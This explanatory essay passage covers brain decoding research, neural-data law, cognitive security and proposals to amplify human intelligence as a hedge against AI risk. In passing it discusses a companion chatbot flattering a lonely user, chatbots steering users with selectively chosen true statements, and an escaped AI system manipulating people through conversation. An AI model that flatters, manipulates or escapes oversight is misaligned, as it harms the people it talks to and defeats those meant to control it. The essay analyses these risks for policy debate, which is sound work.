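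Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implants who had lost intelligible speech through disease or stroke. Three of them tested a system that turned sentences they imagined saying into text in real time. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, trained a system called Brain2Qwerty to reconstruct sentences from brain activity recorded without surgery while 35 healthy volunteers typed them from memory. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, reviewed attempts to decode inner speech from outside the skull, including one by Csaky and colleagues that used a vocabulary of five words.

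| Study | Sensors | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | Implants | Imagine saying sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14–33% word error |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implants | The same, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26–54% word error |
| Levy and colleagues | MEG | Type memorised sentences | 29% character error on average (best person 18%, worst 47%) |
| Levy and colleagues | EEG | Type memorised sentences | 65% character error on average |
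| Csaky and colleagues | EEG and MEG | Silently imagine one of five words | About chance (20% correct) |

An error rate is roughly the number of corrections needed per 100 words or characters. Word and character error rates aren't directly comparable, because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong.

None of these systems can transcribe free thought. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. It did better when people used words to help them with a task. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. A decoder can therefore pick up some private thought from a person with an implant.

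Brain2Qwerty works on people who are moving their fingers. According to CHIP's *Mózg stał się klawiaturą. Czy rewolucja już puka do drzwi?* (2026), the first version was also given the exact time of each keypress and used a language model to correct the text. It sometimes produced the right sentence when the typist had made mistakes. A newer version works without the keypress times. Its average word error was 39% after training on about 22,000 sentences from nine people, but it has not yet been peer reviewed. Because a language model can fill gaps, fluent output may hide how little information came from the brain. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, warn that text from a decoder might be an exact transcription, a reconstruction of the general meaning or just a choice from a list of candidates.

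Brain scanners can recover some nonverbal content. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used fMRI to generate descriptions of videos that people were watching or recalling. UNIAN's *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки* reports on another fMRI system, which reconstructs the picture a person is looking at. It needs about an hour of scans to adapt to someone new, compared with up to 40 hours for earlier systems, but it once reconstructed a cake as three sandwiches. Marcello Ienca, a philosopher and neuroscientist quoted in Channel 24's *ШІ навчився читати думки та відтворювати зображення з уяви людини*, thinks companies could clearly put this research to troubling commercial uses. Nobody can scan a person this way without their noticing. A portable EEG version would be more worrying, but EEG is currently the worst-performing method.

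Marquardt and colleagues, who work for the decoding company nubrain, explain why inner speech is hard to decode. To train a decoder, researchers need to know what a person was thinking at each moment, and to find that out they would need a working decoder. The team used silent reading as a substitute. One person read about 240,000 words over 49 hours while wearing 19 scalp electrodes. The decoder placed the right word among its ten best guesses more often than chance, and its accuracy kept rising with more data. The words came from a screen, so the result is far from reading a private thought. There has also been little replication, and according to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026), nobody had previously published a test of a deep-learning design on more than one inner-speech dataset.

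### Brain–computer interfaces and the race with AI

Some technologists hope that a brain–computer interface, a direct link between a brain and a machine, would let people keep pace with AI. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for founding the implant company Neuralink. UNIAN reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is also pursuing a way to connect brains to AI, but without implanting anything in brain tissue. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Uploading Inc, imagine the technology progressing from decoding commands and language to "bidirectional cognitive exchange".

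Current implants restore abilities that people have lost. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a trial by the company Paradromics whose first participant is a 68-year-old woman with a motor neuron disease. A computer turns her attempts at speech into an audible voice. Dolan's *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* reports that an earlier implant produced 62 words a minute from attempted speech. That speed is life-changing for someone who cannot speak, but it is less than half as fast as a healthy person talks.

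A faster device would still only get thoughts out of the head more quickly. The overseer's main difficulty is understanding and judging what an AI system is doing, so a device that helped her keep pace would have to send information into her brain or improve how her brain works.

Doctors already use deep brain stimulation to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. This is nothing like implanting a belief, but a two-way link that could carry complex ideas would be a far more powerful route for manipulation. Even a device that only reads the brain carries a risk if a language model completes the user's sentences, because, as CHIP points out, they could sound convincing without being what the user meant. An overseer who used such a device to reject a plan would depend on one AI system to pass on her objection to another.

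Kunz and colleagues tested two protections. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and gave another a mental password that the user had to think before decoding began. The second system detected one participant's password with 98.75% accuracy. These measures stop private thoughts from leaking by accident, but someone who controlled the software could retrain the decoder or remove the password.

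The disagreement is therefore about whether people can secure a link to a system more capable than they are. If they need the link because AI has overtaken them, the same AI may also be better than they are at finding the link's weaknesses.

### What the law protects

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect the brain in its constitution, according to the newsletter writer Jonsson. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had recorded from a former senator.

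In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*. The definitions differ:

- **Colorado** covers neural data only if a company uses them to identify someone (Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025)).
- **California** treats neural data as "sensitive personal information" under its consumer privacy act (Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*).
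- **Connecticut** covers measurements of the central nervous system only, under rules that mostly took effect on 1 July 2026 (Spivack and Victory (2025), in *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*).
- **Montana** includes the peripheral nervous system and has the most detailed consent rules, but leaves out information that companies derive from later physical signs of neural activity (Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026)).

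Legislators in other states introduced more bills in 2026. Most would leave enforcement to state attorneys general, but Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that bills in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue. These measures mainly govern who may collect and share data, and do little about what a company's product persuades people to believe.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach in the recommendation on neurotechnology that its member states adopted in November 2025. The recommendation covers neural data and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements and heart rate. It asks governments to keep the use of neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary and to address nudging, neuromarketing and advertising to people while they sleep. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First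 Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out.

The EU AI Act addresses manipulation most directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025) criticises the Act for imprecise definitions and regulatory gaps that make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and calls for continuous independent oversight.

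The difficulty is clear when a companion chatbot agrees with a lonely user every day for a year. No single message distorts the user's behaviour, and the company can argue that it never set out to manipulate anyone. The Centre for Future Generations finds the same weakness across EU law, which legislators wrote for harms that have a distinct cause and happen at a distinct moment. The Centre proposes collective claims based on evidence about whole populations when nobody can prove what harmed a particular person.

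### Three objections

On present evidence, a law that protects only brain data would cover a minor way of reading or influencing people's thoughts. Someone who wants to know what another person thinks can usually read what they have typed. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes chatbot logs as real-time transcripts of people's thoughts, which courts and governments can seize because the law treats them as business records. A log contains the user's exact words, while the best scalp recordings cannot reliably tell which of five words someone is silently imagining. AI can also influence people through the same conversation.

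Defenders can reply that cognitive liberty has always covered more than brain data. Farahany includes generated text, and UNESCO includes other data that reveal mental states. But a wider definition is hard to limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* asks how legislators can draw a boundary when the category might cover anything that reveals mental activity, and whether mental privacy is distinct from other kinds of privacy. A shopping history, for example, reveals preferences. Legislators might do better to regulate particular uses, such as inferring a user's emotional state to sell something.

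Another objection is that laws bind companies and people, while the worst scenarios involve an AI system that nobody controls. Consent requirements and fines would not restrain such a system. The best reply is that regulators have to act before a system escapes. They can require companies to test models for manipulation before release, and they can limit how much intimate data companies store so that an escaped system would have less to steal. These rules also restrain people who already manipulate others. They offer much less protection once a system has escaped, since a sufficiently persuasive one might need only a conversation to manipulate someone. Cognitive security rules can therefore make loss of control less likely, but people would need other means of stopping a system that had already escaped.

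Ginis and Klein raise the deepest problem with their own proposal, which is that human thinking has no specified function. Engineers can recognise a software exploit because it makes a program do something it wasn't intended to do. The vocabulary of computer security can hide this difference. Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* recommends an essay by K. Melton in which "cognitive exploits" act between perception and conscious thought, but advertising, music and a friend's tone of voice act there too. The idea of keeping control over one's beliefs is also uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that people only ever influence their own beliefs, as do their friends, teachers and surroundings.

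One solution is to judge the method instead of the resulting belief. Lying, hiding who is speaking and exploiting a known illness are objectionable whatever the victim ends up thinking. Courts have long recognised fraud and undue influence without a complete theory of the mind. Ginis and Klein themselves cite existing rules on advertising to children, financial services and medical claims. *Position*'s roadmap would add formal models of attacks and defences, and measures of AI's cognitive effects.

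Judging the method works well for the Arup fraud, but it is harder with a chatbot that makes only true statements, chosen to lead a user towards one conclusion. A regulator could ask whether the user would still accept the influence after learning how it worked, but a successful manipulator may also have changed the user's answer. Ginis and Klein note that people often invent a justification after a belief has shifted, if they notice the shift at all. The test would be more reliable if researchers asked people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept and compared their answers with what the system did.

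## The case for strengthening human thinking

Practice, rest and good laws could at best keep people thinking as well as they do today. Some writers on AI risk want to go further and make people cleverer, because they believe nobody alive can work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, makes the fullest case. In the comments on *New cause area*, he writes that he spent about a decade researching how to align AGI, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and concluded that the field was nowhere near solving the problem in time. He now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he defines the strong form as a gain of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points (two to three standard deviations), enough to turn an average person into a genius. He would also like to raise wisdom and judgement, but expects to work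 mostly with IQ because it is easier to measure.

### Ideas, first attempts and abundance

Benson-Tilsen observes that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. It is also easier to make nuclear material melt down than to draw useful power from it. Benson-Tilsen thinks it likewise takes much less understanding to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that turns out well for humanity. If good outcomes depend on difficult ideas more than bad outcomes do, extra brainpower should do more to bring about good outcomes than bad ones.

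He adds that some problems allow only one attempt. A company trying to build AGI can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure, because everyone survives a failed attempt. A team trying to make AGI safe may not survive its first serious mistake, so it has to foresee that mistake through theory. He expects exceptional intelligence to matter most in that kind of work.

The strength of this argument depends on what researchers can learn from weaker systems. If today's models fail in the ways an AGI would, people can find and fix many of the faults by ordinary trial and error, and brilliant foresight matters less. Benson-Tilsen believes that most of the important problems appear only in an actual AGI, and someone who disagrees has much less reason to want amplification.

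People justify building AGI by the cures, inventions and wealth it might bring. His third argument is that there would be less reason to risk building it if millions of extra geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties.

This is the weakest of the three. Companies also build AI for profit, status and a lead over their rivals, and they may expect it to be cheaper and faster than raising a generation of geniuses. The abundance would arrive only after the new geniuses had grown up. Benson-Tilsen partly answers this by arguing that a credible amplification programme could show the public early on that nobody needs to risk everything on AGI. That might affect what voters will tolerate, but would probably have little effect on a company that already has investors and a product.

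### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also borrows an argument from philosophy. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In its original form, the test runs as follows:

1. Somebody judges that changing a parameter, such as average intelligence, would have bad overall consequences.
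2. They consider changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think this would also be bad, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The rationale is that a parameter can usually take many values, and only a few can be better than all their neighbours. It would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at one of those few.

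Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible answers to the challenge. Evolution may already have found the best level, the change may cost too much, it may be too risky, or there may be no moral reason to create people who would have better lives. They find none of these convincing when an enhancement is safe and affordable. The evolutionary answer fails, for instance, because people evolved in a world where food was scarce and reading did not exist.

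They also imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. Everyone takes a gene therapy that exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. Almost nobody would want to put the poison back, although leaving it out has the same result as enhancing people who had never drunk it.

Benson-Tilsen argues that raising human intelligence would probably lower existential risk, because making people less intelligent would not lower it and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. He says that this is not a proof.

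His first premise is more doubtful than the one Bostrom and Ord rely on. They ask about overall consequences, and nearly everyone agrees that a less intelligent humanity would be worse off. His premise concerns only existential risk from AGI, and a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build AGI, or never build it. Someone can therefore believe that lower intelligence would reduce this risk but make life worse in most other ways. That person has no special attachment to the present level of intelligence, so the test does not count against them.

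Bostrom and Ord note that the test is also less conclusive for very large changes, such as strong amplification, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives opponents another answer to the test: laws, schools and habits of persuasion have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid shift in either direction could weaken society's control over dangerous technology. The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues more generally that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

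The test is still a good reply to anyone who simply feels that people are smart enough already, but it cannot show whether smarter people would speed up safety research more than they would speed up AGI.

### Halt first, then enhance

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the plan, governments would try to avoid that race by first halting the development of more powerful AI everywhere. Scientists would then find ways to make people more intelligent, and those people would work out how to align a superintelligence or find some other way forward. Yudkowsky does not expect today's researchers to solve alignment during a pause of a few years or by finding a clever theory. He hopes enhanced people would do better partly because they would stop believing in plans that are going to fail.

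The halt has to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is 25 years of work away and that aligning it would take 40. If amplification doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 12.5 years and alignment would take 20. AGI would still arrive before it could be aligned, and the catastrophe would come sooner. Without a halt, amplification would have to speed up alignment more than 1.6 times as much as it sped up AGI for alignment to be finished first. With an effective halt, any speed-up in alignment would help.

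*Why would making humans smarter help?* is a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It presents enhancement as the most promising of several things humanity could do after an AI shutdown, but advises against relying on enhancement alone. It also addresses the worry that enhanced people would need aligning too, arguing that they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds human may be very different from a human inside.

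The reply is reasonable for the modest gains the page discusses, but less reassuring for someone far outside the present human range. In a comment on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, one reader objects that a central difficulty of alignment is increasing intelligence without changing what the mind wants, and that this applies to people too. People also do terrible things without any enhancement. A shared human nature makes it less likely that enhanced people would be indifferent to everyone's survival, but it does not rule out ambition, tribalism or overconfidence.

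The other weak point is the halt. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AGI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to find a few theorists with ordinary computers. A treaty might therefore stop Red research while Blue research went on. Benson-Tilsen himself guesses that amplification would speed up Blue research more than Red, in which case the plan would help the researchers the treaty had failed to stop.

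Supporters of a halt need to say how they would use the time, because a pause without progress only postpones the danger. One answer is to amplify human intelligence. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* would prefer that whoever first builds a weak superintelligence not let it improve itself, and instead use it to help the best alignment researchers. That would be quicker, but people would have to rely on the kind of system they don't yet know how to trust.

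### How amplification could make things worse

Benson-Tilsen himself has written the longest list of objections to his plan. He describes it as a broad search for anything that might change his mind, and warns that he considers many of the reasons, as presented, false or misleadingly emphasised, though a few give him pause. The list is therefore not a set of findings, and he can support some items better than others.

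The best-supported argument is that clever people already go into AGI research. Money and prestige attract them, especially to Red research, which has grown recently despite loud warnings about extinction. Children who benefited from amplification would grow up hearing the same warnings and being offered the same salaries. Benson-Tilsen's evidence is what people do now, and he has to assume that their successors would behave similarly.

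Other items are guesses. He supposes that very intelligent people may be drawn to technical, ambitious and solitary puzzles such as AGI. Parents willing to use a controversial technology might be more reckless than average and pass this recklessness on to their children. Enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he also speculates that bullying and bad schooling push some gifted children towards AGI research, and says that the share could be 4% or 40%.

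His argument about regulation is also untested, but the reasoning is stronger. Restraining AI requires explaining the danger to legislators, waiting while they absorb it, negotiating with other countries and outlasting the lobbyists. Most of this depends more on time and persistence than on brilliant ideas, and amplification would come too late to help most of the people involved, who would already be adults. Research depends much more on ideas, so amplification could help researchers move faster than regulators. He thinks the outcome might change suddenly once evasion becomes easier than enforcement, as happened with media piracy.

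Alignment research may also benefit less from extra talent than the capabilities research it is supposed to overtake. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and one new training method works with many designs. Progress in alignment often consists of learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand those failures before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment gains most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also gains from many fairly intelligent ones. He assumes that amplification would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and impractical, so it could produce many people of both kinds.

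A reader of the list questioned whether intelligence improves strategic competence much, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilsen appears to regard this as the most important uncertainty. The reader calculated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on existential risk from AI. The 11 million figure is shaky, since it would fall to about one million if the global average IQ were 90 instead of 100.

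The inference has a bigger flaw than the arithmetic, because it overlooks that almost nobody of average intelligence works on the problem either. Whether intelligence makes people more likely to work on it depends on how the rates in the two groups compare, and a tiny rate among the very intelligent could still be many times higher than the rate among everyone else. The observation does show that intelligence alone doesn't direct people towards the problem. Benson-Tilsen accepts that upbringing, other traits and the surrounding culture would matter a great deal.

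Some critics also object on moral and political grounds. One commenter on *New cause area* argues that any discussion of eugenics damages a movement that works with poor countries and wants to welcome people of every race. Another writes that whoever develops the technology will not control its use, and that history suggests a group that regards its neighbours as genetically inferior will mistreat them. Benson-Tilsen rejects eugenic policies and wants the technology to be cheap, legal and available to everyone. He also expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct class. But a dictatorship might not follow these principles, and a bitter conflict over enhancement could distract governments from AI at a critical time.

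### What the methods can do in 2026

Embryo selection is the only method on the list that parents can already use. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each one and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents can choose the embryo with the best score. Companies already sell this screening to reduce the risk of disease, and a score for intelligence works the same way.

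The expected gain is the difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the average one. It depends on the number of embryos and on how much of the variation in IQ the score explains:

expected gain ≈ *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *R*² is the share of the population's variation that the score explains. We divide by two because siblings differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people do. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

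| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 50% (a near-perfect score) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

The first row is closest to a published estimate. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the scores available then would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Scores have improved since, but the formula also tends to overstate the gain. It assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen, and that a score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers. Among strangers, scores partly reflect the effect of growing up in different families.

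An average gain is also far from certain for any one child. Suppose siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, and parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos using a polygenic score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ. The chosen child would still have roughly a 40% chance of having a lower IQ than a sibling from an embryo picked at random.

Even using a near-perfect score to choose among a hundred embryos would gain well under 30 points. Benson-Tilsen therefore puts his hopes in techniques that parents cannot yet use. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from ordinary cells and combine this with selecting over several rounds, choosing individual chromosomes, or making many gene edits. He guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong amplification technically possible within five to ten years.

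Predictions for such methods become less reliable the further they go beyond people who have existed. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* claims that the human population has enough genetic variation to create someone with a predicted IQ of around 1700. This number comes from adding up favourable variants as though their effects never interfered with each other. No one has ever come close to having such a combination, so nobody knows what it would do to a brain. A predicted gain of 50 points for an average person is safer, since people with that level of ability already exist.

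A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. TsviBT (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, reviews the candidates and finds no clear path for any of them:

- **Brain–computer interfaces** have commercial momentum, but it is not clear how a better connection would make somebody much more intelligent.
- **Editing genes in the adult brain** requires a way to deliver the editing tools to enough cells, and many of the relevant genes may do their work only in childhood.
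- **Reprogramming brain cells** to a more childlike state might restore the ability to learn quickly, but it could also damage what the person already knows or cause mental illness.
- **Emulating a brain on a computer** would be very difficult, and he considers it dangerous.

All of them are hard to test. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the many people who already carry them, but someone who tries a new procedure on an adult brain may wait a year to learn about a single case. Benson-Tilsen would count only improvements in the ability to solve hard problems as genuine gains, which excludes drugs that merely keep people awake or lift their mood.

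Little money is available. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which held the grant round he wrote about, planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to projects on human enhancement and empowerment. He estimates that strong amplification would need at least 50 times as much. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* includes a table comparing the methods, but he says repeatedly that he made up the numbers in it.

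### The timing objection

The most common objection is that the children would arrive too late. A commenter on *New cause area* puts the delay at 20 to 25 years from birth to active research. Benson-Tilsen estimates 15 to 20, pointing out that the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at about 20. But von Neumann was exceptional even among very intelligent people.

A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected at the end of 2026 could start research between 2047 and 2052, but today's methods would add only a few IQ points. If strong amplification took another five to ten years to develop, the first children would be born between about 2032 and 2037 and start work between 2052 and 2062. Regulators might delay this further. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thinks doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting larger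 changes, which would take about 50 years, though he calls this a wild guess.

The same commenter expects AGI in five to 20 years and superintelligence one to ten years after that, or between about 2032 and 2056. Only the late end of his range leaves time for enhanced researchers to contribute. Even a deliberate slowdown might be too short. Rodriguez and Cox discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to restrain AI and superintelligence arrives in 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be 13.

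Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be so sure of an early date. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a late date is. As a simple model, suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The table gives the chance that it still has not arrived after a given time.

| Chance of AGI each year | Not here after 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
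|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The middle row assumes a 10% chance of AGI each year, or about an 80% chance within 15 years, which is roughly the level of confidence that Benson-Tilsen considers too high. It also yields the one-percentage-point benefit that *New cause area* expects from bringing strong amplification forward by a decade. The chance that AGI arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is 1.0% at 10% a year, 5.2% at 5% a year, and only about 0.01% at 20% a year.

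Uncertainty about the yearly chance of AGI arriving helps his case. Someone who thinks that chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2% would still see a 22% chance of no AGI after 40 years, almost all of it from the slower, 2% case. People torn between short and long timelines therefore have more reason to invest in amplification than their average forecast suggests.

But the one-point estimate assumes that the danger ends once amplification arrives. If enhanced people had only a one-in-five chance of finding a solution, the benefit at 10% a year would fall to about 0.2 percentage points, before subtracting the harm from faster AGI research. Reducing extinction risk by that much would still be worth a great deal of money, but even a modest error about whether amplification helps or hurts would erase the benefit.

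A halt changes the figures much more. Suppose a treaty cut the yearly chance of AGI from 10% to 1% for 20 years before it collapsed. The chance that AGI had still not arrived after 30 years, when the first strongly enhanced researchers might be starting work, would rise from 4% to 29%. The most ambitious plan for improving human thinking therefore depends on what unenhanced voters, diplomats and inspectors do before then.

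### Training and AI tools for reasoning

Methods that don't alter biology could help those people sooner. There is some good evidence for training in reasoning. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s, researchers gave some volunteers a course of less than an hour on habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. The course improved the accuracy of their probability judgements by 6 to 11% compared with volunteers who did not take it, and the advantage appeared in each of four years.

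The gain is modest, but the skill matters for AI policy, and an organisation could train its whole staff in an afternoon. Questions such as whether a government would fall had clear answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Someone judging whether a new kind of AI will escape control gets no such feedback. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that wisdom may be easier to teach than other forms of intelligence, but points out that it has no equivalent of an IQ test. Without one, a school could not tell whether it was teaching wisdom or only the vocabulary.

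AI might also improve human reasoning. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Foundation and Forethought, promote work on tools for this purpose. For example, a regulator deciding whether a company may release a new model could use three such tools. One would break the company's safety case into separate claims and find the evidence for each. Another would collect private forecasts from several officials before they hear each other's views, then show them where they disagree. A third would keep a record of the forecasts so that the agency could learn whose judgement to trust. The officials would still make the decision, but they would spend less time searching through documents.

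Tools like these could help most where Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to help least. If regulation is slow because explaining, negotiating and checking take so much work, software that does some of that work could speed it up without waiting for a new generation to be born. He is open to funding software, for instance to help groups communicate and coordinate, but he sets a high burden of proof for it.

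There is a little experimental evidence. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. Those who used one of two more capable assistants were 24 to 28% more accurate than those who used a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. One of the capable assistants helped even though the researchers had told it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. People may have used the helpful parts of its answers and discounted the rest, or the conversation may have made them think for longer. One unusual question also strongly influenced the comparison between the two capable assistants.

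The experiment measured how well people did with the assistant, not whether they became better at reasoning without it. This may not matter to the regulator, as long as the tool is reliable, available when needed and independent of the model under review. An agency could test the tool's reliability on old cases with known outcomes.

Better tools would also help people with bad aims. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* warns that coordination software could serve cartels and oligarchies, and that a group with better foresight could use it to gain money and influence, then use those to improve its foresight further. The post recommends distributing tools in ways that limit misuse, and preferring technology that favours defenders. A program that lets anyone check a company's safety claims against the evidence would probably meet these criteria, but one that finds the most convincing argument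 for whatever its user wants would not, even though both might use the same underlying model.

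## The sceptical case

All three programmes depend on the claim that preserving or improving human thinking makes human extinction less likely, which nobody has demonstrated. Researchers can measure whether overseers stay in practice, whether people resist a persuasive chatbot, or whether a short course improves forecasts, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that could show that such gains reduce the risk of extinction. A sceptic can therefore accept nearly all the evidence about AI and thinking and still reject the conclusion that preserving human thinking is a safeguard against powerful AI.

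### The missing premises

The popular argument is that using AI weakens people's thinking, that weak thinking is bad, and that keeping thinking strong would therefore help to avert a catastrophe. This conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Sitting all day weakens people's legs, and weak legs are bad for them, but it doesn't follow that exercise classes would save a town below a failing dam. Whether people escape also depends on how fast they need to run, whether anyone warns them and whether there is high ground within reach.

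Each of the four links needs a premise that the popular version leaves out:

1. **Capacity.** The proposed remedy works. Proof that AI causes a decline is not proof that training or unaided practice prevents it.
2. **Performance.** The ability in decline is the one the critical task is short of. Sharper reasoning won't help an overseer who never sees the commands an agent runs.
3. **Collective decisions.** Organisations act on the better judgement of the people in them.
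4. **Catastrophe.** The decision comes early enough, and no other route leads to the same disaster.

Even people who are very worried about AI doubt the third premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out in *The Problem* (2025) that a cautious project may recognise the danger and halt, but that this does not stop incautious ones. It adds that clear evidence of danger may not create the political will for an international halt.

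Evidence that losing the ability to think well is dangerous supports preserving that ability more than enhancing it, because the harm of weak thinking doesn't show that stronger thinking is better. A pilot who goes blind will probably crash, but a pilot with exceptional eyesight is not much safer than one with ordinary eyesight.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold predictions of extinction to a similar standard. They argue that every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that support for one step doesn't carry over to the rest. Anyone who demands this of predictions of extinction should also demand it of a proposed safeguard. The safeguard has one advantage, since it needs to block only one of the essential steps on a route to catastrophe. But as Sienicki and Sienicki note, blocking a step lowers the risk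 from that route and may leave others open.

### The argument as a product

Writing the argument as a multiplication makes its assumptions explicit:

reduction in risk = *B* × *h* × *c* × *p*

- *B* is the baseline risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if nobody does anything extra for human thinking.
- *h* is the share of that risk on routes that run through human decisions, where a different decision would have averted the catastrophe.
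- *c* is the share of those cases in which human capacity is what fails, as opposed to incentives, authority or access to information.
- *p* is the share of those failures that the programme would prevent.

The two cases below are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these numbers.

| Factor | Doubtful case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (*B*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Runs through human decisions (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
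| Human capacity is what fails (*c*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Failures prevented (*p*) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Reduction in risk** | **0.25 percentage points** | **3.6 percentage points** |

The risk falls from 10% to 9.75% in the doubtful case and to 6.4% in the hopeful case. The reduction is about 14 times larger in the hopeful case, although none of the numbers in either case is absurd.

The baseline matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, reported in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), of a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. A baseline of 0.9 would make both results nine times larger if the other factors stayed the same, but anyone using MIRI's baseline would have to adjust them too. MIRI's figure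 is so high because it expects a superintelligence to outmatch any human, which is also a reason to lower *p*.

The factor *h* is hard to pin down, because people decide to build, fund or release every AI system. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, powerful systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Only the first could happen without anyone making a good decision. This suggests that *h* is high, but settling the question would take evidence about particular routes.

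But if *h* includes every decision to build, *c* must be smaller, because many of those decisions go wrong for reasons unrelated to ability. A chief executive who understands the danger but builds the system anyway for fear that a rival will do it first doesn't lack the capacity to think. Defenders who count such people in *h* can't also assume that clearer thinking would change their minds.

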